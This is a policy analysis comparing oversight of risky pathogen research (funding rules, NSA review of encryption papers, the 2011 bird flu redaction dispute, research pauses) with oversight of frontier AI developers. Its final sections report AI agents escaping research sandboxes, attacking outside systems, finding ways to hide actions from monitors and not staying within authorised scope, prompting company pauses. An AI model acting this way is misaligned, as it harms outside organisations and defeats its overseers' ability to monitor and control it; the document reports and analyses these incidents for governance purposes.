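### What exists so far

The national panel was due by 18 October 2026, and guidance for universities by 17 November. The law firm Jones Day (2026) summarised the policy in a newsletter on 17 November but did not report that either was in place. No obvious public announcement of either had appeared by early December, although agencies can issue guidance with little publicity. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review entities.

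The government had already missed earlier deadlines. The May 2025 executive order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). That period ended in early September 2025, and the new policy came out more than ten months later.

The 2025 suspension continues while the review panel is delayed. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that projects already flagged as potential dangerous gain-of-function research remain paused. Without a panel, scientists with these projects can't get approval to resume or revise their plans to meet reviewers' objections.

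### The limits of federal money

The government can enforce this chain because universities need its grants, especially those from NIH, which describes itself as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research.

The policy also covers some work that the government doesn't pay for. A university that receives federal life-science money has to check all its life-science research against the definitions, including projects with private sponsors. Each year, it must report any dangerous or potentially dangerous work among these projects to its main federal funder. But the prohibition applies only to federal funding, so the policy wouldn't forbid a university from doing a banned experiment with a foundation's money. The university would have to report the experiment, and officials strongly encourage universities to have plans for stopping such work.

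Institutions with no federal funding have even fewer duties. Officials encourage them to adopt equivalent procedures and warn that failing to do so "may affect future eligibility for federal funding and contracting". This warning could influence companies that hope to win government contracts but would matter little to others. According to the policy, closing this gap will take new legislation. For now, a working group will explore laws and regulations that could cover private work.

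The 2026 policy and the Fink report's plan therefore have the same limit, because both work through research funding. The Asilomar guidelines were applied through NIH funding, and the Fink committee proposed to extend them when public money paid for most of the research it was worried about. A rule that relied on public research grants would miss most leading AI developers because they don't depend on those grants.

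### What oversight costs

The best quantitative evidence on whether oversight hinders research comes from the select-agent laws. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) examines the published literature on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws took effect. It counts papers and authors, and uses shared authorship to map which institutions worked together. For comparison, it also covers research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the laws didn't cover.

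The study found that the field grew under the laws, with more papers, researchers and newcomers after 2002 and generally more collaboration between institutions. But authors also left the field faster, which didn't happen in *Klebsiella* research. The largest effect was on efficiency, as the cost of a paper in US funding rose roughly two- to fivefold.

The laws probably don't account for all of that increase. Funding for biodefence rose sharply after the anthrax letters, and some of it paid for new laboratories and vaccine development, which don't quickly produce papers. The select-agent rules also require physical security and background checks, which cost more than filling in an attestation. The figure is more useful as a warning that oversight can be expensive than as an estimate for the 2026 policy.

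A more recent study, *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025), looked at the people who carry out the reviews. It analysed a two-day workshop held in Nevada in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Most participants supported the aims of the 2024 policy, but many didn't know how to apply it.

Some participants asked basic questions. One wanted to know whether a risk mitigation plan meant changing the organism, limiting what researchers could publish, or not doing the research at all. Another didn't know whether all of their roughly 200 existing projects would need a new review. One university's administrators had stopped preparing because they expected guidance from the funding agencies. Participants also complained that the government had added duties without funding them.

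They also doubted that the paperwork would make anyone safer. One predicted that principal investigators would "become wordsmiths" and learn to describe their work in ways that avoided review. This is a serious problem for a system based on attestations, because an auditor who reads only the proposal will see the same careful wording as the first reviewer. Gillum and colleagues cite earlier research showing that high-status investigators often resist safety requirements, and these investigators may also be the hardest for a committee of their colleagues to refuse.

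The workshop is limited evidence because its organisers invited the participants and the policy they discussed never took effect. The study therefore records expectations rather than measured costs or evasion. But the 2026 policy relies on many of the same people, and its broader definitions will probably give them more to decide. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will complicate the rules.

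The 2026 policy responds to one complaint by requiring agencies to issue guidance and answer institutions' questions. It also adds annual training, record-keeping and a new review entity at each institution, but provides no dedicated funding for them. A large university can spread the cost over hundreds of grants, but a small college with one microbiology laboratory may decide that even harmless research isn't worth it.

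### Outside review of AI developers

A private AI developer usually sets its own capability thresholds, chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. Pathogen policy divides the equivalent jobs among a scientist, a university and a funding agency. All three may want a project to go ahead, but they can catch one another's mistakes.

Outsiders mostly test models by agreement with the developer. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release. The UK's AI Security Institute and independent groups such as METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, do similar work.

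Because these arrangements are voluntary, the developer has a lot of control over what evaluators see and when, and it may also control what they publish. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR said this condition applied to none of the other reports on its website. METR has said that it doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest. But it still needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model, and the company might refuse a group that has been too critical in the past.

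The weakness of biological review therefore recurs in AI, and in some ways it is worse. A university can ask virologists elsewhere to assess an influenza proposal, and they may know almost as much about the subject as the applicant. But often only an AI company's employees know how it trained a new model or how the model behaves in internal use, and many of them own shares in the company. Delaying a major model can also cost a company far more than losing a grant costs a university.

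But AI evaluators have one large advantage over biologists who review pathogen proposals. The biologists have to predict the result of an experiment that hasn't happened, whereas AI evaluators can often test the model itself. A second evaluator can then repeat the test, which makes a biased assessment easier to expose if both evaluators get the same access. Companies also don't always judge in their own favour. OpenAI, for example, put GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level.

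In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators may not need the company to refer cases to them, whereas the NSABB had to wait for referrals from the government. They could notice a problem during training, before the company has a finished model to sell.

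How much embedded evaluators help will depend on their terms. An evaluator who can't publish without the company's approval, or whom the company can dismiss at will, would have little more leverage than an employee. Evaluators who work with a company's staff every day may also come to share their assumptions. Paying evaluators from an independent fund and moving them between companies would reduce both risks, though the companies would have to trust them with valuable secrets.

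Illinois and California have gone further than voluntary promises, with legislation since 2026 on audits of AI developers and on the auditors. Unlike the federal pathogen policy, state law can bind a company that takes no public money. But it doesn't by itself make the auditors independent. If a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the developer. A regulator could instead assign the auditors, or recheck a random sample of their work, much as the 2026 pathogen policy allows for negative attestations. Rechecking would probably work better for AI than for pathogens, because the regulator could rerun the tests instead of rereading the forms.

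## Withholding results

Reviewers who notice a danger only after the research is finished can still try to keep the results from spreading. US officials tried this with encryption in the late 1970s and with bird flu in 2011. Both times they had little legal power over the scientists, who went on to publish. AI developers face a similar decision whenever they consider releasing a model, but they have more ways than a virologist to share their work without giving up control of it.

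### Encryption papers and the National Security Agency

Until the 1970s, encryption research in the US was done almost entirely by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way to exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Although they had used no classified material, the NSA regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal agency history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014).

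In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society about to host talks on the new encryption methods. He warned that the society and its authors could be prosecuted under arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress the research. Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that Inman cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

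Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer whether he could publish. The lawyer thought it was legal, but warned that if a court disagreed, the university couldn't pay Hellman's fine or go to jail for him. He also advised against letting two graduate students give their own talks, because a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. At the conference that October, the students stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work, and the government took no action.

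The government's legal position was weak. In a 1978 memo, the Justice Department concluded that using the arms export rules to stop private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. But Pierce (1984) notes in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that the memo was not binding, and the rules stayed in force. Courts took up the question in the 1990s in lawsuits over encryption source code.

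Patent law gave officials more power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid inventors to disclose an invention that threatens national security, even if they developed it privately. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described it to anyone except federal agents. Officials gave him no reasons, no end date and no information about how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received an order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted both orders the same year. *Stopping Science* (Banisar, 1999) reports that the NSA called the orders "mistakes".

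Inman also sought a law restricting cryptographic research, like the one covering nuclear weapons data, but it had no chance in Congress, so he turned to persuasion. At his request, a national association of universities set up a study group, which in 1981 proposed a voluntary trial. Authors would send papers to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The agency would return them promptly with any suggested cuts or delays, explaining its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers would have to take part or follow the advice.

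Davida was the only member of the study group to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. The NSA, by contrast, worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It found security problems in two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how they were resolved. Pierce wrote that researchers had largely ignored the scheme, although he relied on a book published in 1982. Inman, however, told Corrigan-Gibbs that the scheme lasted a decade, then "fell apart" as the uses of encryption multiplied. According to Banisar, by 1999 almost no cryptographers submitted papers unless they had a relationship with the agency.

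The field published fewer than 100 papers a year at the time, so 46 suggests that the scheme had more support at first than Pierce allowed. But participation was voluntary, and the count doesn't include papers that others published without asking.

Wallerstein thought the scheme would be hard to copy. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and the NSA had the expertise to judge their papers. AI is a far larger field, and its biggest conferences each receive more than ten thousand submissions a year.

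Secrecy also made voluntary restraint harder. Hellman had tried to avoid sensitive subjects before the dispute, but NSA staff wouldn't tell him which subjects were sensitive. Pierce's history of press censorship suggests that clear instructions help. In the Second World War, US officials issued a narrow code identifying the military information to withhold, and the press generally complied. A voluntary scheme in the First World War had largely failed because publications outside it printed the information anyway.

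### Classified or open

The Corson panel of 1982 favoured openness for most university research but identified a small "gray area" that might need restrictions short of classification. Research fell into this area only if it had military uses and was close to practical application, if publishing it would give an adversary a short-term military benefit, and if only the US or friendly countries already had the knowledge.

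The Reagan administration did not introduce controls on this gray area. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as National Security Decision Directive 189, made classification the means of restricting federally funded fundamental research. Fundamental research here means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The directive cited the Corson panel's finding that universities and open research had contributed only a minor part of the technology reaching the Soviet Union.

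The academic community was relieved, although *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described a loophole in NSDD 189 and its cover memorandum. After the attacks of September 2001, Rice (2001), then national security adviser, confirmed in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189* that the policy would remain in effect.

But according to the National Academies, the government can generally classify only information that it owns, controls or has had produced for it. It also can't classify basic science that isn't clearly related to national security. Nuclear weapons information and patent applications have separate rules. Even where classification is possible, it suits a weapons laboratory much better than a scientist who needs to warn health agencies in dozens of countries.

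### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams funded by NIH reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its to *Nature*.

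The US government asked the NSABB to review both. In December 2011 officials announced that the board had unanimously advised publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board also wanted a way to give those details to researchers with a legitimate need. Its members later explained in the two journals that they considered the potential harm unusually great.

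The journals delayed publication. *Science* said its decision would depend heavily on whether the government produced a clear plan for sharing the omitted material with responsible scientists. In January 2012, leading flu researchers paused this kind of experiment. The following month, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would do more for public health than publishing partial versions quickly.

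The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised papers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's with some further clarifications.

The board gave several reasons for changing its advice. It had new information about the research and no longer thought the papers would immediately enable dangerous misuse. It also heard evidence that knowing the mutations could help countries monitor bird flu, and it thought international cooperation depended on sharing information freely. According to the National Academies, the board also changed its advice because the government could not require anyone to withhold the material. NIH's director had told the board, on legal advice, that it had no authority to redact manuscripts.

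Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted. It is hard to tell how much the new evidence changed members' minds and how much they were influenced by seeing no workable alternative. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

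The Dutch government had meanwhile tried to control Fouchier's paper through export law. European Union rules required a licence to export certain pathogens and the technology for producing them, and officials said sending the revised paper to a US journal would count as an export. Fouchier objected but eventually applied for a licence, which the government granted in April 2012.

Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court, arguing that the rules exempted basic scientific research. A district court ruled in 2013 that Fouchier had needed the licence. In 2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds, without settling whether scientists need permission to publish such work. By refusing a licence, Dutch officials could have blocked publication, which the NSABB had no power to do. But they would still have had to work out how to share the findings with the people who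 needed them.

### Why redaction failed

By the time the board read the papers, the experiments were finished and many people knew about them. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Drafts had also gone to co-authors, journal staff, referees and government advisers. The most sensitive findings were short enough for any of these people to pass on in conversation.

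The board's plan also depended on sharing the details with flu laboratories and health agencies worldwide without publishing them. US law offered no good way to do this. Classifying the details, if that was even possible, would have excluded many of the foreign scientists who monitor bird flu. If officials had kept an unclassified copy to distribute, members of the public could have requested it under freedom of information law. The National Academies note that this law can cover information the government holds but doesn't own. If the scientists had shared the details privately, export controls could have applied to the parts cut from the papers, and each foreign recipient might have needed a licence.

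Someone would also have had to decide which recipients were legitimate. Countries had agreed in 2011 to share flu viruses with the World Health Organization's laboratories in return for a fairer share of benefits such as vaccines. A country that supplied viruses but couldn't see the resulting research might have stopped cooperating.

Clear legal authority might not have been enough to keep results secret either. Pierce describes a 1979 case in which a federal court blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about nuclear weapons design. A statute supported the government's case, but the government asked the court to lift the order after another source made the information public.

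### Earlier control

After the dispute, US policy focused on deciding which experiments to fund. Under the 2012 DURC policy, agencies could still ask researchers to limit where and how they communicated their results, or to redact them voluntarily. But by June 2017 no agency had reported using redaction under the policy, according to a White House official quoted by the National Academies. In April 2012, the government revised the NSABB's charter to remove its general role in reviewing specific experiments.

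In 2013 the US health department adopted a funding rule for experiments that might make H5N1 spread between mammals through the air. One condition was that the researchers expected to share the information broadly, so the department shouldn't fund an experiment whose results would be too dangerous to publish. The US government's 2026 policy goes further by prohibiting funding for a whole category of dangerous research.

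Controlling research at the funding stage avoids having to recover knowledge that has already spread, but officials have to recognise the danger before the research begins. The NSA failed to do this with RSA, a widely used encryption system and one of the most important results in cryptography. It reviewed and approved a grant application from Ron Rivest, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who later used the money to help develop RSA. According to the internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, his proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

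A funder can also agree publication terms with researchers before any results exist, though these terms bind only those who take the money. In 1980 the National Science Foundation gave a grant to Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors, after the NSA warned that publishing his results could harm national security. He had to report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to this wording, and the foundation negotiated different terms for Rivest's next grant.

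Journals remain a last check before publication. Revill and colleagues report that some publishers have policies to review manuscripts for biosecurity risks, and that funders are adding similar assessments. An editor can reject a paper, but its authors can send it to another journal or post it online.

### The case for openness

Publication lets other scientists find mistakes. Hellman and Ralph Merkle, one of the students from the 1977 conference, published an encryption scheme that other researchers later broke. If the scheme had stayed secret, people might have trusted it for longer. Publication also lets researchers repeat an experiment and check whether its result is strong enough to guide public policy.

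The bird flu papers were directly useful for surveillance, but less so than some supporters suggested, because many countries collected few samples and were slow to analyse them, and a mutation's effect can depend on the rest of the virus. The findings could also guide work on vaccines, although making and distributing a vaccine takes months.

Encryption supports openness more strongly, since companies and individuals needed the same protection as governments. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) cites the Corson panel's warning that "security through secrecy" would chill science and weaken US technology. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that people adopted strong encryption more slowly, and the harm to intelligence gathering was therefore less dramatic, than he had feared. He said that in hindsight he would have been more interested in how quickly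 the new systems could protect private and government information.

The benefits of openness depend on how quickly defenders can act. A company can replace a broken encryption scheme or repair a software flaw, sometimes within days. Protecting the public from a new flu strain takes much longer, and an attacker might need to succeed only once. Openness is therefore easier to justify for encryption than for the details of a potential pandemic virus.

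### Releasing a model

Publishing a model's weights, or trained parameters, differs from publishing a paper because a paper only describes how to do something. A reader of the bird flu papers would still have needed the virus, a laboratory and considerable skill. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets a working system and can use it without knowing how its developers built it. A user of a biological model would still have to make whatever it designs.

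AI developers can describe a model in a paper, keep its weights private and let people use it through their own servers. They can then refuse dangerous requests or close an account. The virologists Fouchier and Kawaoka didn't have this option, because they couldn't let anyone use their findings without revealing them.

In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, because it worried that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. During the delay, it worked with outside researchers to study possible misuse and ways to detect the model's writing.

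In August, before OpenAI released the full model, two graduates of Brown University published their own version, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The staged release gave researchers about six months before others could download a similar model. When OpenAI published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That doesn't show whether the delay prevented any harm, because the model might have caused little harm even without the delay.

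Some developers of biological models publish the weights but exclude sensitive data from training. Evo 2's training data left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on those viruses as a result. But further training on viral data, much of which is public, can restore some of the missing ability, so excluding the data is a better safeguard against casual misuse than against a skilled team.

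One response is to restrict the data itself. In 2026, researchers writing in *Science* proposed "biosecurity data levels", modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Most biological data would stay open. A small share, such as data linking a virus's genetic changes to its ability to spread, would have stricter controls, including vetting of users. These controls would do little about data people have already copied, but they could work for data from new experiments. Funders could require researchers to deposit sensitive results in a controlled database as a condition of their grants.

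### Could managed access have worked in 2012?

The NSABB's original advice was a form of managed access. No system for this existed in 2012, but *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) shows how one can work. The paper is about the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. The researchers published their findings but withheld some data and code.

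The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, manages access to the withheld material. Applicants must give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and experts review each request. The material is tiered by hazard, and approved users must accept conditions on its use. The researchers also arranged funding to keep the system running and planned for what happens if IBBIS can no longer manage it.

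This solves some of the problems from 2012. An independent organisation holds the data, so US officials don't need to keep a copy that could be subject to a freedom of information request. The researchers agreed to the restrictions before publication, so nobody had to force them. *Science* also had a working system to assess, whereas in 2011 it was waiting for the government to propose one.

Limiting access to approved users would still have been difficult for the bird flu papers. The people who most need the screening data are DNA companies and a fairly small group of researchers. But flu laboratories in dozens of countries had reasons to see the bird flu findings, and reviewers would have had to decide which governments to trust. An approved user could also have revealed a few mutations much more easily than a large set of data and code.

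Managed access doesn't remove the legal uncertainty either, because moving the data to a non-profit doesn't exempt it from export controls, and the Dutch courts never settled how those controls apply to scientific papers. A voluntary system also can't stop a scientist who insists on publishing everything.

AI could also make redaction less effective. Leaving out a method only helps if readers can't easily work it out from the published results. As AI systems get better at planning experiments, they may help more people figure out the omitted method, including people a managed access system would turn away.

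## Pausing research

A pause stops one kind of research while people work out whether and how it should continue. It takes effect before there are results to withhold, and unlike a ban, it is meant to be temporary. Pauses are rare in biomedicine. Flu researchers announced one in January 2012. In *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, Grady (2012) wrote that the US had seen only one other, the moratorium of 1974 to 1976 on some genetic engineering. The US government has since paused pathogen research twice, and in 2026 AI companies began to halt parts of their own work.

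| Pause | What stopped | What would end it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu researchers, January 2012 | Experiments making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible in mammals | 60 days of discussion, later extended for safety reviews | About a year |
| US government, October 2014 | New funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | A new federal policy | 38 months |
| US government, May 2025 | Federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research | A new policy, and later also agency guidance and review mechanisms | Still in force in early December 2026 |
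| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some training of its latest models | Stronger safeguards | Two weeks, longer for its largest run |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | The first stage of training its next model | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety | At least six weeks |

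### The bird flu moratorium of 2012

On 20 January 2012, 39 researchers announced in *Science* and *Nature* that they would voluntarily pause their research for 60 days to allow time for international discussion, as Bio-IT World's *Flu Researchers Voluntarily Pause* (2012) reported. Fouchier and Kawaoka, whose disputed bird flu papers were still unpublished, both signed. According to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, they had promoted the idea with Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, the board that had just advised cutting material from their papers.

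The pledge covered research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily in mammals. It also covered experiments with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). The two laboratories therefore had to stop working with the strains they had made. The signatories said they would keep testing strains that emerged in nature.

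Nobody could punish a signatory who broke the pledge. It seems to have held anyway, probably because few laboratories could do these experiments and the leading ones had signed.

The 60 days ran out without an agreement, and the researchers extended the pause so that governments could review safety conditions. Canada's public health agency had decided that such viruses needed the highest level of laboratory containment, but a Dutch commission found that the enhanced level-3 laboratory in Rotterdam was still adequate. That October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that scientists with approval from their governments and institutions should go back to work.

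The researchers resumed their work in January 2013. *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, the letter announcing the decision, argued that the benefits of the research outweighed the risks because H5N1 might become transmissible between mammals in nature anyway. Scientists working in the US or with US funding elsewhere had to wait longer because US officials had not yet set conditions for the research. In February, the US health department published its rule for funding these experiments.

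The moratorium gave governments time to decide how to contain the viruses, but it did much less to settle whether anyone should make them. The same scientists who wanted to restart the research decided that the pause had served its purpose.

### The funding pause of 2014

The White House announced the next pause after a series of accidents at federal laboratories. In June 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax because a laboratory had not killed the bacteria properly before sending them on. In July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. The CDC then revealed that one of its laboratories had contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1 and shipped it to another laboratory.

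These accidents showed that some of the country's best-equipped laboratories could lose track of dangerous material. None involved gain-of-function research, but a similar mistake with a virus altered to spread between people could start a pandemic.

On 17 October the government stopped new funding for research reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. It asked scientists already doing this work to stop voluntarily, whoever was paying for it. An agency head could exempt a project that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

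NIH at first stopped 21 projects and later let ten of them continue. The pause affected several projects run by Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina. One aimed to adapt the MERS virus, which was then killing people in the Middle East, to mice so that scientists could test drugs and vaccines on them. Adapting the virus to mice makes it more harmful in a mammal, so the pause covered the work. NIH later exempted work of this kind.

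Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, had campaigned for limits on these experiments before the pause. When the pause ended, he said the experiments had produced modest scientific knowledge and done almost nothing to prepare the world for pandemics, while risking an accidental one. He called the new review framework a small step forward. Samuel Stanley, then chair of the NSABB, welcomed the return of funding because he thought nature was the greater threat and scientists needed to stay ahead of it.

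Lipsitch and Stanley disagreed about the value of the experiments. A pause can't settle that question, but it can give officials time to assess the risks and write rules, as this one did. The government commissioned a formal risk-benefit assessment, and the 2017 framework required review of proposals for such experiments before they were funded. The framework turned out to have gaps, but without the pause, officials would have had less reason to finish either it or the assessment.

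But the work took a long time. The NSABB delivered its recommendations in May 2016, 19 months into the pause, and the White House issued guidance based on them in January 2017. As the National Academies noted that year, the projects still couldn't restart until agencies had set up their own reviews. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, 11 months after the White House issued its guidance.

The pause also had limited reach. Privately funded laboratories could ignore the request to stop, and US policy applied in other countries only where US money was involved, as it had been in Fouchier's work in Rotterdam, which NIH helped pay for. Other governments could still fund the same experiments themselves.

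The 2014 pause was probably worth having. It stopped some useful work, but exemptions reduced the loss, and it led to a review system that might not otherwise have existed. Ending it a year earlier would have been better.

### The suspension of 2025

The 2014 pause had named three kinds of virus. Executive Order 14292, signed by President Trump on 5 May 2025, suspended federally funded research on any infectious agent or toxin if the research increased its ability to cause disease or spread, and could have significant consequences for society.

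NIH acted within two days. The Congressional Research Service reports that the agency stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and told grant holders to look for such work among their current projects and identify safe ways to halt it. Halting it safely matters because a laboratory can't simply abandon infected animals. There was no guidance yet on how to carry out the suspension, and by 9 May no other agency had told its researchers what to do. Scientists therefore had to decide whether their work fell under a broad new definition that the government had not yet explained.

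The order directed that this research be suspended at least until a new policy was ready. In its July 2026 policy, the U.S. Government extended the suspension until the new reviews were ready, and by early December it had lasted 19 months. Because the policy bars funding for dangerous research, the suspension now mainly delays the "potential" cases waiting for review.

Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes several critics of the new restrictions. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, argued that ending the funding would weaken the country's main defence against outbreaks. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. Neither quantified the lost research. The benefits of the suspension are just as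 hard to measure, because nobody can count the accidents it may have prevented.

The 2014 and 2025 pauses share a design fault. If officials are late, the pause continues, which harms scientists who can do nothing to speed things up. But with a fixed end date, officials could let risky work restart by doing nothing. A temporary review panel, ready from the first day, would be better because it could clear urgent or low-risk projects while officials wrote the permanent rules.

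### AI companies in 2026

OpenAI paused training in August after its AI agents attacked the software company Hugging Face and early evidence indicated that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the attack, the company halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Other research and customer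 products continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*.

OpenAI used the pause to strengthen the barriers between its training systems and the internet, attack its own defences to find weaknesses and extend its automated monitoring of the models. It estimated that the monitoring required about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and this extra computing was still needed after training restarted.

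OpenAI also adopted a rule for much smaller pauses. If the monitoring system raises its most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. The biological pauses had no comparable rule that combined a clear trigger, a deadline and a default of stopping work.

The August measures did not prevent another incident. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use that involved tools, and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

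The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI ended that halt on 1 October. The company had paused training after teams of AI agents tried to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems, and that the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding this from its monitors.

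OpenAI published this account on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. A day earlier, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI may well have met its condition for resuming, but outsiders have mostly had to rely on OpenAI's own statements.

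In late September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was closer to withholding a result than to pausing research, since the model already existed. Shelving the release kept the model from the public but didn't by itself remove the risk to OpenAI's own systems.

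Anthropic's first halts came after its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It stopped external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Stopping evaluations prevents accidents during testing, but it also delays the information a company needs to decide whether a model is safe, so such pauses should be short.

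In November, Anthropic went further without an incident to prompt it. It delayed pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, until at least January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, or how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved staff to safety work and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. It is hard to judge the importance of those fixes without knowing how serious the vulnerabilities were.

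*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN, which attributes the shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors.

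Anthropic's earlier safety policy included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February dropped that pledge, and under it Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The company has since shown that it will sometimes slow down in a close race, so critics were wrong to take the change to mean it would never stop. But any pause is now at Anthropic's discretion, and outsiders can't hold it to the pledge it withdrew.

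### When a pause is useful

OpenAI's September halt lasted 11 days and the 2014 pause lasted 38 months, largely because the tasks were so different. OpenAI had to find and repair faults in systems it controlled. US officials had to consult scientists who disagreed about the value of the experiments, write a policy and get agencies to apply it. Pauses work better for repairs, which engineers can finish, than for arguments about acceptable risk, which may never end. If a pause depends on settling such an argument, officials need to decide in advance what would count as enough discussion.

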